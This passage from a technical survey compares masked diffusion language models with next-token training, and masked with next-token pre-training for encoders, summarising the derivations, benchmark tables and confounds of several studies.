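2. When $m$ tokens are still hidden, the next one is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss is therefore the average loss over the hidden tokens.
3. Adding up these averages for every $m$ from $L$ down to 1 gives the expected loss over all orders:

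$$J=\sum_{m=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_{|\mathcal{M}|=m}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}-\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right].$$

This gives each particular set of $m$ hidden positions a weight of $1/\bigl(m\binom{L}{m}\bigr)$, since there are $\binom{L}{m}$ such sets. The diffusion loss gives the set exactly the same weight. A rate of $r$ produces it with probability $r^m(1-r)^{L-m}$, and

$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{r}\,r^m(1-r)^{L-m}\,dr=\frac{1}{m\binom{L}{m}}.$$

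The diffusion loss is therefore the average, over all orders, of the negative log-probability that a chain-rule model would assign to the text. Because the logarithm is concave, this average is at least the negative logarithm of the text's average probability over orders. The loss is thus an upper bound on the text's true negative log-probability, and the two are equal when every order gives the same probability.

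In the example with two cities, a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 nats on the first word it fills in, whichever blank that is, and zero on the second. The total diffusion loss is therefore $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$, the correct negative log-probability for one city out of two. The pseudo-log-likelihood was zero because it included only the second step.

Uniform rates also help with mode blindness because they make every number of hidden tokens, from none to all, equally likely. In a 512-token sequence, about 1% of masks leave at most four tokens visible, which practically never happens at a fixed rate of 15%. The disadvantage is noise at low rates, since a rate of 1% hides about five tokens and multiplies their loss by 100.

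### Unmasking in steps

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, describe the usual way to generate text from such a model:

1. Start with placeholders at every position after the prompt.
2. Predict all the hidden tokens and fill them in.
3. Put placeholders back at some of the positions just filled, so that the share still hidden follows a falling schedule.
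4. Repeat until nothing is hidden.

To write 100 tokens in four steps, the program fills all 100 positions, then hides 75 of them. It refills those 75 based on the 25 it kept, hides 50 of them, and so on. It can choose the positions to hide at random, as the theory assumes, or hide those where the model was least confident. Hiding the least confident ones should produce fewer clashes, because words that are each almost certain can't depend much on one another.

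Using fewer steps makes generation faster but increases parallelisation error. In one step, the program would fill every blank independently and write *New Angeles*. With one token per step, it avoids this error but needs as many passes through the network as a decoder does. Each pass also takes more computation. A decoder can store the keys and values of earlier tokens because later tokens never change them. In a model with attention in both directions, every new token affects all the others, so the model has to recompute their keys and values.

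Some models combine bidirectional and causal attention. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), divides text into blocks of 64 tokens. Each token attends to all tokens in its own block and in earlier blocks, but to none in later blocks, so the program can store the results for finished blocks.

Parallel generation can also be accurate in theory. Wu and Cai study how many training texts a masked diffusion model needs. Earlier bounds could grow with the number of possible texts, which is about $10^{89}$ for 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Wu and Cai prove that the number of training texts needed grows only polynomially with the length, the vocabulary and the number of states if the data roughly follow a mixture of hidden Markov trees, in which unobserved states arranged in a tree generate the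 words. The theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting network and that the parallelisation error is small. Their Transformer also uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax in attention, so the theorem doesn't describe today's models exactly.

### Training on the same text many times

Next-token models learn faster than masked diffusion models when each text appears only once in training. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite estimates that masked diffusion needs up to 16 times as much computation to reach the same loss on held-out text. They thought masked diffusion might need more passes over the data rather than more data, so they trained 100 models of each type on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 passes. Both types had the same Transformer architecture, apart from the attention mask.

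With 100 million distinct tokens, the best next-token model stopped improving after 50 passes, at a loss of 3.71 (a perplexity of about 41). The best diffusion model reached 3.55 (about 35) after 500 passes and was still improving. After a single pass, at the recommended model sizes, the next-token model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. Spreading the probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens of the vocabulary gives 10.82, so the diffusion model was hardly better than that. One pass was only about 190 steps, so both models had barely begun to learn.

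Repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for about four passes in next-token training and about 100 in diffusion training. Prabhudesai and colleagues also estimate that the computation at which diffusion overtakes next-token training grows with the 2.17th power of the number of distinct tokens. Doubling the amount of distinct text therefore multiplies that threshold by about 4.5, so diffusion is attractive only when text is scarce compared with computation.

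The lower loss came with better results on most tasks. In a larger test with 500 million distinct tokens, the diffusion model did better on seven of nine benchmarks. It scored 79.1% against 67.8% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 22.3% against 15.1% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute diffusion's advantage to the variety of orders in which it predicts tokens. A decoder trains on the same prediction problems in every pass over the data, while random masks create new ones. They tested this by training next-token models on text in several fixed random orders as well as the natural one. With 16 orders in total, the loss after 100 passes was close to that of diffusion. Hiding some of the input tokens while keeping the natural order did not help.

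### Token dropout and weight decay

Gao and colleagues reached a different conclusion in October 2025. They trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One version kept the next-token objective but suppressed a random share of the input tokens, a method they call token dropout. They drew the share from 0 to 1 for each sequence, as in diffusion. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

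| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Next-token | 46.8 |
| Next-token with token dropout | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-token with stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| Next-token with ordinary dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3 |

Token dropout gave nearly all of diffusion's gain without changing the order or the direction of attention. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and ordinary dropout, which switches off random units inside the network, reduced overfitting and did even better. The plain next-token model had started to overfit after about 28 passes over the data, so diffusion's advantage was partly due to a badly regularised baseline.

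The two groups disagree about whether hiding input tokens helps next-token training. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested it on a much smaller model with far less text, and blocked attention to the hidden tokens at every layer. The two groups' explanations are compatible, though, because shuffled orders and missing words both make a repeated text look new.

In June 2026, Xu, Wu and colleagues tested regularisation on both types of model, using 100 million distinct tokens (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*). The table shows losses on held-out text.

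| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, diffusion models perform better at every size, which reproduces the earlier result. Weight decay 8 to 16 times as strong improves both types of model, but it helps the next-token models so much more that the diffusion models no longer perform better. This second comparison does not clearly favour next-token training, because the diffusion figures are only upper bounds. Xu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for the strongly regularised next-token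 models, whereas for the diffusion models they reused that weight decay and left the other settings unchanged.

The last row adds a second next-token loss on a copy of the text with up to half of its tokens masked. This helps even with strong weight decay. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, it lowered the average loss over five runs from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that, at 200 to 400 million distinct tokens, the method helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, but it requires a second pass through the network at every step. The effect on benchmarks is less clear. The largest gain was 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the model trained without masked inputs scored 45%, worse than guessing.

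Masking is therefore useful as a regulariser when text is scarce, and a next-token model can get most of that benefit without becoming a diffusion model. These experiments used at most 3 billion distinct tokens, a tiny fraction of what large generators train on.

### Speed and variety in a small comparison

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compares a next-token model with a masked diffusion model on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model trained for 20,000 steps, or between six and seven passes over the data. The diffusion model took 113 minutes and the next-token model 108, so a training step takes about the same time for both. The next-token model's loss was lowest at step 14,000 and then rose, while the diffusion model kept improving until training ended.

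The final losses, 1.62 for the next-token model and 3.41 for the diffusion model, can't be compared. Vicentino's diffusion loss lacks the weight that would make it an upper bound on the text's negative log-likelihood. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, partly because it had a module that received the current noise level. Each model was trained only once.

The stories differed most in how they began. Of 1,000 stories from the next-token model, 99.8% started with the word *Once*, and only 3.3% had a five-word opening that no other story shared. For the diffusion model, 93.4% had a unique five-word opening. Vicentino sees this as greater diversity, with somewhat weaker grammar. Measures over the whole text differed much less. For example, the share of distinct word pairs was 0.297 for diffusion and 0.275 for next-token.

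Varied openings aren't better if nearly all the training stories begin with *Once upon a time*. One diffusion sample opened in the middle of a conversation and reached *Once upon a time* two sentences later. We can't tell which model reproduces the training stories' openings better without knowing what proportion of them use that phrase. The samplers also differed, as only the diffusion model had a repetition penalty and a high starting temperature, both of which favour variety.

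### Too much heavy masking

The training of Steerling-8B suggests a limit to the value of using many masks that hide nearly everything, even if such masks teach a model the overall proportions. Madsen and colleagues drew the model's mask rates from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre rose from 20% to 80% over 1.2 trillion tokens, so that training began with easy examples. In a test with a smaller model, this schedule had done about as well as uniform rates, with very slightly lower loss.

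In the full run, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, peaked near the midpoint, when the centre of the distribution reached about 50%. It then fell by roughly a quarter of its peak value, to 29.8%. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, also declined over this period, while scores on three other benchmarks did not fall much.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the decline to the heavy masking because the two began together. That is plausible but not conclusive because other parts of the training schedule were changing too. Training on another 10 billion tokens, partly to repair the damage, raised MMLU to 41.6% with a balanced mixture of text but only to 30.3% with code alone. The recovery evidently depended heavily on the choice of data, so we can't infer from it how much of the decline came from the mask rate.

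Their scaling experiments give a clearer reason to limit heavy masking. Ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 24% when 10% of the tokens were hidden, but by only 3% when 90% were hidden, because so little context remained that even a much better model could hardly guess better. In Cai and Shi's artificial example, one nearly empty text in ten was enough to correct the proportions, so most of the training could still use texts with more context to learn from.

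## Masked against next-token pre-training for encoders

A decoder can't attend to the tokens it has to predict, so next-token training can leave the text intact and compute a loss at every position. Letting all positions attend to each other after this training turns the decoder into an encoder. Researchers disagree about whether this produces a better encoder than masking does, and two large comparisons from 2025 seem to contradict each other.

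### The objectives side by side

For a text of $T$ tokens, the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{next}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

| | Masked | Next-token |
|---|---|---|
| Each position attends to | All positions | Itself and earlier positions |
| Context for a prediction | Visible tokens on both sides | All earlier tokens |
| Positions in the loss | 15% to 50%, depending on the mask rate | Nearly all |
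| A token's prediction comes from | Its own position | The position before it |

Masked and next-token models predict from similar amounts of context. In a 1,000-token text with 40% of the tokens hidden, the masked model makes each prediction from 600 visible tokens, while the next-token model uses 500 earlier tokens on average. The context differs in position, because the next-token model always has the words just before the target and never the ones after it.

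In an early comparison, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right control model for BERT, and masking beat it by ten points on SQuAD. But they also kept the control's attention left-to-right during fine-tuning, so no word in the passage could attend to anything on its right. The ten-point gap therefore doesn't show how useful the same pre-trained weights would have been with attention in both directions.

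### Thirty-eight models on the same text

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, fine-tuned every model with attention in both directions, regardless of its pre-training objective. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of English web text, presented in the same order each time. They tested the models on twelve datasets in more than 15,000 fine-tuning runs, with six learning rates and five random seeds.

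The masked models in this table used a 40% mask rate. The retrieval scores are much higher than on BEIR because each system only had to rank documents that annotators had labelled.

| Parameters | Objective | Classification | Finding names | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | Masked | 84.9 | 92.1 | 49.4 | 75.8 |
| | Next-token | 82.8 | 92.2 | 39.3 | 72.8 |
| 610 million | Masked | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
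| | Next-token | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |
| 1 billion | Masked | 88.2 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 80.0 |
| | Next-token | 82.7 | 92.5 | 44.5 | 78.7 |

Masking did better than next-token pre-training on classification and retrieval, and far better on question answering. The two objectives did about the same on finding names. At 610 million parameters, the next-token model led by half a point on that task, but the lead disappears when the comparison is with a masked model trained at a 20% mask rate, which scored 92.8.

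The ReCoRD dataset, in which the model fills a blank in a question with a name from a passage, inflates the gap in question answering. The 610-million-parameter masked model scored 39.9 on it and the next-token model scored 0.4. The near-zero score suggests that the next-token model never learned the task during fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps. On SQuAD the gap was about eight points, which is still large and close to BERT's ten.

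The next-token models first used two-way attention during fine-tuning, which may have lowered their classification scores. On MNLI, the largest next-token model scored 71.9, below the medium one's 75.5. *BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, tested the same switch on two existing decoders. The switch improved retrieval and the labelling of single words but lowered scores on XNLI, the multilingual version of MNLI. Some of the masked models' lead on classification could therefore come from pre-training with two-way attention rather than from the masking objective.

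### Why next-token training is quicker at first

Early in training, the 610-million-parameter next-token models scored higher than the masked models on everything. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute this to better data efficiency, but their checkpoints allow a more exact explanation, which is that masked models make fewer predictions per step. At a mask rate of 40%, a masked model needs 5,000 steps to make as many predictions as a next-token model makes in 2,000.

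| Objective | Steps | Predictions | Classification | Finding names | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 2,000 | 4.7 billion | 73.6 | 89.5 | 26.9 | 47.8 |
| Masked | 5,000 | 4.7 billion | 72.5 | 89.4 | 27.9 | 54.5 |
| Next-token | 5,000 | 11.9 billion | 78.6 | 91.2 | 34.3 | 65.2 |
| Next-token | 10,000 | 23.7 billion | 80.6 | 92.1 | 38.6 | 71.0 |
| Masked | 20,000 | 19.0 billion | 85.6 | 92.0 | 48.4 | 76.2 |

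After 5,000 steps each, the next-token model leads by 2 to 11 points. After 4.7 billion predictions each, the two models are within about a point on three of the four kinds of task, and the masked model is ahead on retrieval. Most of the next-token model's early lead thus seems to come from scoring more positions per step. This second comparison is imperfect because the masked model had trained on more text by then and the learning rate was still rising for the first 2,000 steps.

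Later in training, the model learns more from a masked prediction than from a next-token prediction. In the last two rows, the masked model scores five points higher on classification after fewer predictions.

This also fits BERT's learning curves, in which the masked model led on MNLI almost from the start. In the newer experiment, the masked model overtook the next-token model on MNLI between 12 and 24 billion tokens, which corresponds to 9% to 18% of the way through BERT's run.

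Models pre-trained on next tokens were also less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning, which matters to anyone who can't test six learning rates. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that next-token training followed by masking makes the choice of mask rate less important. The evidence for this is weaker, because that test used masking for only 2,000 of 42,000 steps, which left little room for the mask rate to affect the results.

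### Mask rates in the same experiment

The masked models also provide an independent check on the advice about mask rates, with a training length between those used by Wettig and colleagues and by Park and colleagues.

| Mask rate | Question answering, 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion | Retrieval, 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.7 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
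| 30% | 51.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| 40% | 49.4 | 62.8 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| 50% | 48.7 | 64.0 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 79.6 | 82.0 |

Higher mask rates improved retrieval at all three model sizes, as they did for UltraBERT. On question answering, the smallest model did best at 20% and the largest at 40%. On classification, no mask rate was clearly best for the smallest model, while the medium one did best at 20% and the largest at 40%.

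The dip at a 30% mask rate is strange. For the largest model, SQuAD 2.0 fell from 73.0 at 20% to 66.1 at 30%, then rose to 75.0 at 40%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe the curve as U-shaped but do not explain it. The trade-off between predictions and context gives no reason for a middle rate to be the worst. The runs at 30% may simply have gone badly, although it is odd that this happened at two model sizes. Each rate had a single pre-training run, and the published error margins cover only the fine-tuning. If chance in pre-training can move question answering scores by several points, other differences of that size in this experiment may also be due to chance.

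### Next-token training first, masking second

If next-token training is quicker at first and masking is better later, it makes sense to use them in that order. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split 42,000 steps between the two in different proportions, with a 40% mask rate in the masking stage.

| Next-token steps | Masked steps | Classification | Finding names | Question answering | Retrieval |
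|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,000 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 | 32,000 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 21,000 | 21,000 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 42,000 | 0 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Using about a quarter of the training steps for next-token prediction gave the best result in every column. However, a stronger masked baseline was available. With a mask rate of 20%, masking alone scored 87.6 on classification, 92.8 on names and 65.0 on question answering, which reduces the two-stage model's lead on the first two to 0.3 points. The two-stage model still beat the best masked model at any mask rate in every column.

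Runs with equal numbers of steps also differ slightly in computation. The 610-million-parameter model has about 460 million weights in its layers and 148 million in its output matrix. If a masked model scores only the hidden positions, a next-token step takes about 17% more computation than a masked step. Using next-token steps for a quarter of the run raises the total by only about 4%, too little to change the result.

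With this split, the lead on retrieval was 5.0 points in runs of 12,000 steps but almost vanished in longer runs. The lead on classification was 0.6 points at 12,000 steps, 0.2 at 22,000 and 0.9 at 42,000, so it shows no sign of shrinking up to 100 billion tokens.

A second experiment more closely resembles converting a finished decoder. It began with a masked model and a next-token model that had each completed training on 100 billion tokens, including the final lowering of the learning rate. Both then received another 52 billion tokens of masked training. The former next-token model ended ahead on classification (88.4 against 87.5), named-entity recognition (92.7 against 92.1) and, barely, retrieval (80.7 against 80.5), but was still behind on question answering (66.6 against 67.7). Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that starting from an existing decoder is currently the best way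 to get a strong encoder.

### Ettin's paired encoders and decoders

Weller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the Ettin models. At each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, they trained an encoder and a decoder with the same shape, data and schedule, changing only the attention and the objective. Most pairs trained on about two trillion tokens, but the largest trained on about 667 billion because computing time ran short.

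They then converted each decoder with 50 billion tokens of masked training on their best data (about a third as many for the largest model). The retrieval scores here are nDCG@10 on MS MARCO, a set of real web searches.

| Parameters | MNLI: encoder | Decoder | Converted decoder | Retrieval: encoder | Decoder | Converted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
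| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

On MNLI, conversion did not improve the smaller models' scores and slightly lowered those of the larger ones. The 400-million-parameter encoder beat the converted billion-parameter decoder by 2.3 points. That comparison favors the encoder, which was trained on three times as much text, but the encoder that matched the decoder in both size and training data won by even more.

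On retrieval, conversion closed about two thirds of the gap at 400 million parameters and more than nine tenths at a billion.

Weller and colleagues also did the reverse conversion, giving each encoder a final phase of next-token training. At the larger sizes, these models were much worse at generating text than the original decoders. At all six sizes, however, they scored higher on MNLI than the decoders whose training had ended with masking (89.4 against 87.6 at 400 million parameters, for example). For classification, the objective used for most of the training evidently mattered more than the one used last.

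### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree that a fairly short phase of masked training brings a decoder close to an encoder on retrieval. They disagree mostly about classification, and their experiments differ in almost every relevant setting. The table uses the 610-million-parameter models from one study and the 400-million-parameter models from the other.

| | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Weller and colleagues |
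|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 100 billion tokens | About 2 trillion tokens |
| Masked training afterwards | 52 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Mask rate afterwards | 40% | 15% |
| Masked predictions afterwards | 21 billion | 7.5 billion |
| A hidden token's prediction comes from | Its own position | The position before it |
| Masked training of the baseline | 152 billion tokens | About 2 trillion tokens |
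| MNLI: converted and baseline | 84.0 and 83.3 | 87.6 and 91.3 |

The studies differ most obviously in how much of the training used masking, which was a third in one study and about 2.5% for the Ettin decoders in the other. The Ettin decoders' lower mask rate widens the difference further, since it gave them about a third as many masked predictions to learn from.

In a related explanation, Weller and colleagues argue that a model still benefits from next-token training at 100 billion tokens because it learns from every token, and that this advantage runs out in longer training. The disappearance of the retrieval lead after 12,000 steps supports this, but the classification lead didn't shrink. Training at their scale could still remove the classification lead, since a faster start matters little once encoders saturate.

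The shifted target is another possible cause of Ettin's failure on MNLI, but it is unlikely to explain the failure alone. In *The early bird catches the \_\_\_*, an ordinary masked model predicts *worm* at the blank. The converted Ettin decoders predicted it at the preceding *the*, because a decoder has already learned to predict each token from the position before it. This could leave the model better suited to generation than to classification. But Boizard and colleagues used the same shifted target for 10 billion tokens, and their converted decoders gained 0.8 and 2.7 points on XNLI over the originals.

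The baselines don't explain it either. The converted Ettin decoders had slightly more training in total than the encoders that beat them.

Researchers could run a decisive experiment with the Ettin checkpoints, because the team released a copy of each model for every 8.5 billion tokens of training. They could convert the same decoder after 100 billion, 500 billion and two trillion tokens, using masked phases of 50, 200 and 500 billion tokens, and compare each result with an encoder trained on the same total number of tokens. If the MNLI gap depends on the share of masked training, then that share is the cause. If the gap grows with the length of the first phase even when the share stays fixed, then a long next-token run has an effect that masked training can't undo. Repeating one of these conversions with the ordinary target and a 40% mask rate would settle the smaller questions about the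 target and mask rate.

### Converting decoders that already exist

Many teams will never train both models from scratch. They can download a decoder that a large company has already trained, so converting it may still be the better choice even if the result is slightly worse. This is especially true above a billion parameters, where few encoders are available. Weller and colleagues expect converted decoders to keep performing better at that scale. They also think an encoder with 3 billion parameters would probably beat today's leading decoders of 7 billion or more on embedding tasks, but nobody has tested this.

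LLM2Vec, a 2024 method by BehnamGhader and colleagues, made this kind of conversion popular. It removes the restriction on attention, trains the model briefly on masked tokens with the shifted target, and finishes with contrastive training, which teaches the model to give matching texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones. *NeoMME* (2026) lists two recent successors, Liquid AI's LFM2.5-Encoder and the BidirLM models.

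Some later projects skipped the masked phase and went straight to contrastive training. Boizard and colleagues tested the two phases separately and together on Gemma3 with 270 million parameters and Qwen3 with 600 million. On MTEB, which uses the vectors without fine-tuning the encoder, contrastive training alone beat masked training alone by more than 13 points. But it lowered scores on tasks that require fine-tuning, such as XNLI. Masked training followed by contrastive training matched or beat both on every task.

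Longer conversion can make a model forget material that the new training text doesn't contain. When Boizard and colleagues extended the masked phase from 10 to 30 billion tokens of English, the Gemma model lost 7 points on Arabic retrieval and 2 on XNLI, and the Qwen model lost 2 points on code search. Averaging the weights of the converted model with those of the original decoder recovered much of the loss without further training. Replacing a fifth of the English text with other languages, mathematics and code also helped, and the two remedies worked best together.

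The smallest finished BidirLM encoder matched mmBERT, a multilingual masked encoder, despite having 10% fewer parameters. The 600-million-parameter version beat EuroBERT, another masked encoder, by more than a point across a set of fine-tuning tasks. Ettin's result therefore doesn't generally rule out making competitive encoders from decoders. However, the comparison can't establish that next-token training is the better start, because the original decoders had trained on undisclosed data.

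### A next-token detour in medical training

Engineers often adapt an encoder to a field such as medicine by continuing its masked training on texts from that field. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, replaced most of this masked training with next-token training. They started from ModernBERT and its French counterpart, restricted attention to earlier positions and trained the models to predict the next token. They then restored two-way attention and returned to masked training for a tenth as many tokens. The control models used masking throughout, on the same data. Each score is the average F1 over eight French or eleven English tasks.

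| Language and size | Tokens in main phase | Masking throughout | Next-token detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150 million parameters | 10 billion | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, 350 million | 25 billion | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English, 150 million | 10 billion | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| English, 150 million | 50 billion | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English, 350 million | 50 billion | 77.9 | 78.7 |

The gains range from 1.2 to 2.8 points in French (before rounding) and from 0.3 to 0.8 in English. The smaller French model improved on all eight tasks, but most of its gain came from classifying and coding long clinical documents, and it hardly improved at finding medical terms. The larger French model improved on five tasks. The smaller English models improved on seven of eleven tasks at each setting.

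Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the difference between languages to the starting models. ModernBERT had probably already been trained on medical papers, while the French model had been trained on general web text. That is plausible, but the language, data and tasks all differed at the same time.

Faster learning could again account for much of the benefit. Over 10 billion tokens, the detour makes 10 billion predictions, while the control, with a 30% mask rate, makes 3 billion. In English, the detour with 10 billion tokens scored 77.8, about the same as masking with 50 billion, although the two runs used different mixtures of text. Training a masked control until it had made as many predictions as the detour would help to settle this.

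### Freezing layers during the detour

The final model never uses next-token prediction, so Touchent and de la Clergerie looked for what the detour had left behind. They compared models layer by layer with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two models consider the same texts similar:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $K$ is the dot product of one model's vectors for two texts, after centring, and $L$ contains the same products for the other model. A CKA of 1 means the texts have the same relations to each other in both models.

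Two masked runs with different random seeds also differ, so the difference between detour and control should be divided by the difference between seeds. This ratio was between 5 and 44 in the lowest eight of the 22 layers and close to 1 in the middle and upper layers. The models still differed even when the return to masking was as long as the detour.

To find out whether the change in the low layers matters, they froze some of the layers in the smaller French model.

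| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Masking throughout | 58.9 |
| Detour, all layers trained | 61.6 |
| Detour, lowest eight layers frozen during the next-token phase | 59.3 |
| Detour, middle seven layers frozen during the next-token phase | 61.2 |
| Detour, lowest eight layers frozen during the return to masking | 61.2 |

Freezing the low layers during the next-token phase removed most of the gain, while freezing the middle layers removed little of it. Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude that the benefit depends on changes in the low layers. But they didn't freeze the low layers during ordinary masked training, which would be an important control. If that also lowered the score by two points, the low layers would matter for learning medical text whatever the objective.

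The benefit also isn't located in the low layers after training. On one diagnosis task, with the encoders frozen, the detour model scored 7.1 points higher than the control. Copying its low layers into the control made the control slightly worse, and copying the middle layers recovered only 35% of the gap. Layers that trained together depend on each other, which makes these results less contradictory than they seem.

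### The long-document test

If next-token training scores every position, the resulting encoder might represent long documents more evenly. Touchent and de la Clergerie inserted a sentence with a medical fact, such as a drug dose, into documents of 512 to 8,192 tokens. They then used a small classifier to predict from the start token's frozen vector whether the document contained a given fact. The classifier was right 62.2% of the time with the detour model's vectors and 51.6% with the control's.

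Half of the cases were positive, so guessing scores 50% and the control had learned almost nothing. Its reported decline from 57% on short documents to 43% on the longest can't be a loss of information over distance, because 43% is worse than guessing. The test set had 225 pairs (15% of 1,500), or about 45 per document length, which is too few to trust a trend. The overall difference between the models is better supported, but neither could do the task reliably.

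All of these experiments used medical text in two languages, and the largest model had 350 million parameters. The freezing tests covered only the model with the largest gain.

### Both objectives at once, and a Turkish encoder

A model can also train on both objectives throughout, rather than on one after the other. Touchent and de la Clergerie describe AntLM, a 2024 system that alternates between the objectives on successive passes over the data and switches the attention to match. It gained 2.2 points as an encoder and 1.0 as a decoder. *GPT or BERT: why not both?* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024), an entry to the BabyLM contest, also combines the two in one model. These experiments used very little text (10 million words for AntLM), and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues leave repeated alternation at their own scale to future work.

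Yılmaz and colleagues adopted the two-stage recipe for MoganBert-TR after a short test of 10,000 steps. One model predicted masked tokens throughout, while the other predicted next tokens for the first quarter and masked tokens after that. Small classifiers trained on the frozen vectors did about equally well, averaging 78.6 for the masking-only model and 79.2 for the two-stage model. In searches with the raw vectors, the two-stage model put the right passage in the top ten for 26.3% of queries, compared with 9.9% for the masking-only model.

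They attribute the difference to how the vectors are distributed. In the masked model, a single direction accounted for 28% of the variance, so all texts scored as similar in searches based on cosine similarity. In the two-stage model, the figure was 12%. A trained classifier can ignore such a direction, which would explain why the masked model did worse only at search.

The test ran each method once and stopped early in training, when next-token training has its largest advantage. The full run used a smaller share of next-token training (36 billion of the 217 billion tokens before the final phase), which Yılmaz and colleagues did not test.

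The finished MoganBert-TR no longer shows the advantage in its raw vectors. Random pairs of sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.94 and 0.92 for two Turkish ModernBERTs trained only with masking. After fine-tuning, MoganBert-TR scores 77.7 on TabiBench, a set of 28 Turkish tasks, and the other two score 77.6 and 77.9. The three models differ in data and tokeniser, so these similar scores don't rule out a small benefit from the next-token stage.
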